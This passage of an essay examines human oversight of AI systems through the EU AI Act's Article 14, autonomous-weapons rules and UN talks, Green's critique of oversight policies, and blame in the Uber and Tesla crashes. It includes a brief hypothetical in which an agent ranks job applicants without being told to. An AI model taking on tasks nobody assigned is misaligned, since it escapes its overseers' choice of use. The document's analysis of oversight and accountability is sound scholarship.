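Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, make a different criticism of calibration. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches and asks an AI tool for advice. It recommends the left path because it is shorter. The left path is indeed shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures his head. The recommendation was correct and he was right to believe it, but these facts do little to show whether he decided well. He might have done better to wait, turn back or call someone with more experience.

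One account distinguishes three levels at which an AI could help. It can recommend an option, help a person choose a strategy for deciding, or help them work out their goals and alternatives. Calibrating trust addresses only the first level, where the person decides whether to accept the recommendation. This works for what the account calls small-world problems, where people know the options and possible outcomes. In large-world problems, people don't know all of these and may change their goals as they go, partly under the AI's influence, so there may be no correct answer against which to calibrate their trust.

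Benk and Sokol's claim is narrower than their title. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and they don't say that trust is irrelevant. Lee and See's definition also fits the hiker's case better than Benk and Sokol acknowledge, because it ties trust to a person's goals, and the hiker's goal was to get down safely. The tool was good at measuring distance, but he trusted it to keep him safe, which is overtrust with low functional specificity.

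Calibrated trust in an agent's answer doesn't help when the goals themselves are unsettled. A programmer needs it when she asks whether a command will delete live records, which is a small-world question with a definite answer. But whether the shop should patch its payment module or replace it depends on how fast the business will grow and how much risk its owner will accept, and nobody knows either yet. If the agent recommends a replacement, the programmer would learn little from how often its past recommendations were right. The agent could help her more by asking what the owner wants, explaining what each choice would rule out, and leaving the decision to the people who have to live with it.

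## What do laws require of the person in control, and who answers when control fails?

Developers mostly decide for themselves how often an agent asks questions or admits failure, while lawmakers have concentrated on the people who supervise it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, one of the most detailed rules on human oversight, covers AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include software that ranks job applicants, like the program that led Herbert to reject April. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

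### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Limits set beforehand, like those of Wood's commander, would therefore probably not be enough by themselves. But the paragraph does not require a person to approve each output, so having a person on the loop can satisfy it.

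Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Paragraph 3 requires stronger oversight where the risks and the system's autonomy are greater. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

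Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do:

- (a) understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

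Herbert had the power described in clause (d), since he could have interviewed April anyway, but he had no reason to use it. Clauses (a) and (c) would have helped him more. If the provider had told him how the software performed for different groups of applicants, he might have known when to doubt it.

Clause (b) is the weakest, because someone can know about automation bias and still defer to the machine. A provider could argue that a warning in the manual is enough, but a similar short reminder had mixed results when researchers tested it. Clause (e) is harder to apply to an agent than it looks. If the programmer stops her agent halfway through moving customer records to a new table, the shop may be left with two incomplete tables. To reach a safe state, the agent would have to finish the step or undo it.

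Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Governments can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers it disproportionate, although a false match can do serious harm in these areas.

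Article 26 requires employers, as deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the provider's instructions, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers people, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Neither article places a duty on Herbert personally, so if he approves every recommendation unread, the regulator's case is against his employer or the provider.

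### When it applies, and to which agents

None of this is in force yet. The rules for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit and policing, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, which Annex I covers, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

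In the meantime, EU data-protection law gives people some protection by restricting fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company therefore can't always escape the restriction by adding an employee who follows the score.

Article 14 applies to few general-purpose agents, because a system's classification depends mainly on the purpose its provider intended. The programmer's coding agent repairs a web shop, which is not a use listed in Annex III, so the article doesn't cover the agent even if it can delete every customer record. The Act's separate rules for developers of general-purpose models require documentation and, for the most capable models, work on systemic risks, but they contain no equivalent of Article 14's list for the person supervising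 a session.

The legal position changes if her employer starts using the same agent to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes its provider and must meet the design requirements for a model it did not build and can't inspect. How this applies is less clear when nobody decides on the new purpose. A manager might ask an agent to deal with an inbox that includes job applications, and the agent might rank the applicants without being told to. The Act's categories depend on somebody having chosen the use in advance, which often doesn't happen with agents.

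### Judgment and control in the rules for weapons

The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires training and realistic testing. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use in the field.

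The American government has long said that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and that judgment doesn't require manual control of the weapon. A commander exercises judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use it. Wood's anti-tank weapon could meet this standard without anyone watching it after launch.

A United Nations body, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), has spent years on a different phrase. It meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The word "control" adds a requirement beyond judgment, because a commander can judge carefully before launching a weapon whose effects nobody can then limit. The draft also said that control should ensure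 that the weapon's use and effects comply with international law.

For this, the draft said that states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and should prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a human. They should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it deactivates or destroys itself. A weapon that nobody can recall could therefore still meet this last measure if it has a timer. Wood's weapon, set to switch off after an hour and kept away from farmland, seems to meet most of these measures.

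The term "context-appropriate" also leaves room for indirect control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegates whether the term acknowledged that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. Those who want a human decision on each attack would have to answer no. Türkiye in effect answered yes, stating for the record that the text should not require constant direct control in every phase. Its statement, in a UN transcript, refers to "control and human judgment", so the final version may have dropped "context-appropriate".

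The group's definition matters as much as the phrase. The draft defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. On the last day the chair added that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people choose a class of targets and the weapon determines which objects belong to it, but may not if people choose a particular formation themselves. So a weapon ordered to destroy every armoured vehicle in a map square would count as autonomous, while one ordered to destroy a tank column that soldiers have already identified might not. This partly answers the question that divided Wood from his opponents, because the chair distinguishes deciding on a class of targets from deciding on its members.

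Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition, because a person formally approves each one. Under the draft, states were to reduce automation bias in autonomous weapons, where the bias mostly affects the people who plan and launch them. The draft had no such provision for recommendation software, the kind of system Wood expects people to defer to.

### Where the weapons talks stand

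The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a Washington Post investigation, summarised by 谭 in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, American and Russian diplomats had provisions deleted on the last day of talks. The deleted text required weapons to work predictably and reliably, called for attention to ethics, and required a human to review AI-identified military targets before a strike. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

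The report of those deletions rests on three unnamed sources and documents the newspaper saw, but Austria complained openly. Its delegate regretted that "important paragraphs" had gone and that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The deletion of predictability and reliability is especially significant because Roff and Moyes put them first on their list of what meaningful control requires.

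American policy may be changing in the same direction. The Post noted that several of the deleted provisions resembled parts of Directive 3000.09. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, and the department had not published a new version by late September. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes the more basic problem that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

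The review conference was supposed to decide whether to turn the experts' work into a treaty, but it ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate one. As JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains, the convention works by consensus, so the United States and Russia could block a proposal that most governments supported. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that favoured a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia said the existing laws of war were sufficient.

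The expert group instead has until the end of 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning the text still included the word "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three both were gone, reportedly because Russia objected. Løvold, whose newsletter supports a treaty, concludes that states which want one must now pursue it elsewhere. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". It commits the group to drafting a text, but Russia or the United States can still veto the outcome in 2028.

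### Green's objection to oversight rules

All of these rules assume that a suitable person, properly equipped, can oversee the machine. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green argues that this assumption is usually false. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made by software alone, some emphasise that officials may depart from its advice, and others require the human contribution to be meaningful. His argument runs roughly as follows:

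1. The policies let governments use algorithms that everyone knows make mistakes, on condition that a person supervises them.
2. People can't reliably do this, because they are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong.
3. The condition therefore gives little protection to the people whom the decisions affect.
4. Officials and vendors can nevertheless cite it to show that the algorithm is safe, and blame the supervisor when it isn't.
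5. So oversight rules help to legitimise flawed systems.

An earlier experiment by Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen supports the second premise. People who predicted how criminal defendants would behave before trial did worse than a risk-assessment algorithm even when they could see its predictions, and they couldn't judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. The poor results of Anthropic's paid testers also support the premise. But the people in Yan's study did much better, so the premise is truer of some arrangements than of others.

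The last step is harder to establish. It assumes that without a promise of human oversight, some agencies would have given up the algorithm or had to improve it, and nobody can observe what they would have done. The argument also applies less strongly to Article 14 than to the policies Green mainly had in mind, because Article 14 comes on top of requirements for accuracy, data quality and risk management. Some people also want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. April might reasonably want a person to hear her appeal even if that person is no better than the software at predicting who will do the job well.

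One reply is to keep oversight but test it first, for instance by planting errors. If overseers caught all 14 of 14 planted errors, this would show, at 95 percent confidence, that they catch at least about 80 percent of similar errors. The test would need repeating because attention declines. A company that found its reviewers caught only one error in seven could hardly keep describing them as a safeguard. Article 14 doesn't spell out such a test, but a regulator could argue that nobody knows whether people can oversee a system "effectively" until someone measures it.

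Green would shift the duty from individuals to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve. This puts the burden on the people who can change the system or decline to buy it. The process would be slow, and it suits a welfare office better than a web shop, whose owner doesn't answer to voters. But a private employer could still require evidence that the planned oversight catches an agent's mistakes before deploying it.

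### The moral crumple zone

Green's fourth step is about blame, which the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already studied. She uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest human. Elish developed the idea from the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where early accounts focused on the operators' errors. The problem differs from a responsibility gap, in which there is nobody to blame, because someone is blamed more than they deserve.

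In the best-known road traffic case, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel as the safety operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict her path. It detected an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at this point to prevent false alarms from triggering hard braking, so Vasquez heard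 an alert only 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down. Police found a television show was streaming on her phone, and concluded that she could have stopped in time if she had been watching the road. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show and was looking at work messages on another device. The safety board named her inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators, and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

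In 2019 the prosecutor who reviewed the case found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, and no court decided how much of the fault was Uber's.

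Elish's term fits this outcome only in part. Vasquez was not a scapegoat, because she had one main task, knew what it was, and could have done it by looking up. She was responsible because of choices she made earlier in the trip. But people who watch a machine that nearly always works stop paying attention. Uber knew this or should have known it, yet it removed the second operator and did little to check on the first. Vasquez received a criminal punishment for a predictable lapse, while Uber received none for the decisions that made the lapse likely.

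### A verdict that split the fault

A civil court can divide responsibility more finely. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. When he dropped his phone and bent down to find it, the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

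Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive, and had encouraged them to expect too much of it. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent at fault and Tesla 33 percent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

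The jury thus treated McGee's overtrust as his own fault and also as something Tesla should have designed against. His case came out differently from Vasquez's largely because of the kind of proceeding, and the verdict doesn't show that he was less careless. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a crime, while a civil jury in Florida can assign a percentage of fault to everyone who contributed. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, and other juries have sided with Tesla.

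### The programmer who pressed yes

Suppose the programmer approves her agent's fortieth command of the afternoon and it deletes the shop's customer records. Nobody has died, so she is very unlikely to face a criminal charge, but the Uber case shows how the argument against her would go. Her one task at that moment was to read the prompt, and the log records that she pressed yes. She seems to have had a better chance to prevent the harm than Vasquez, who got a fifth of a second's warning, because the agent waited for her answer. But that chance was real only if the prompt told her that the command would reach live data.

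Her employer acted much like Uber if it gave her the agent without training, set a deadline that left no time to read, and never checked whether its reviewers catch errors. In many countries an employer must pay for harm its staff negligently cause to others at work, so she would probably not have to compensate the customers herself. She could still lose her job over an error that most people in her position would have made, and a freelancer would have less protection.

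The Tesla verdict suggests that the agent's developer might share the liability, especially if its advertising or default settings led users to expect more protection than they had. Evidence of what the developer knew would matter. Anthropic, for example, has published the figures on how readily people approve its agent's commands. A lawyer for the shop could use these to argue that a developer can no longer treat a click on "yes" as a safeguard. The developer could reply that it published the figures to explain why it had added a better safeguard.

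Such a claim would still be harder to win than the one against Tesla, which was about death and injury. American courts often leave purely financial losses to the contract, and software contracts usually limit what the developer owes. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover lost data only if it isn't used professionally, so they don't cover the shop's records.

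In California, a law in force since January 2026 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. None of the parties could therefore escape liability there by blaming the agent, though they can still argue about one another's share of the fault. If the log contains only the programmer's approval, it will help whoever wants to blame her. It would be fairer to also record what the prompt displayed, how long it was on her screen, and how many other prompts she had answered that day.
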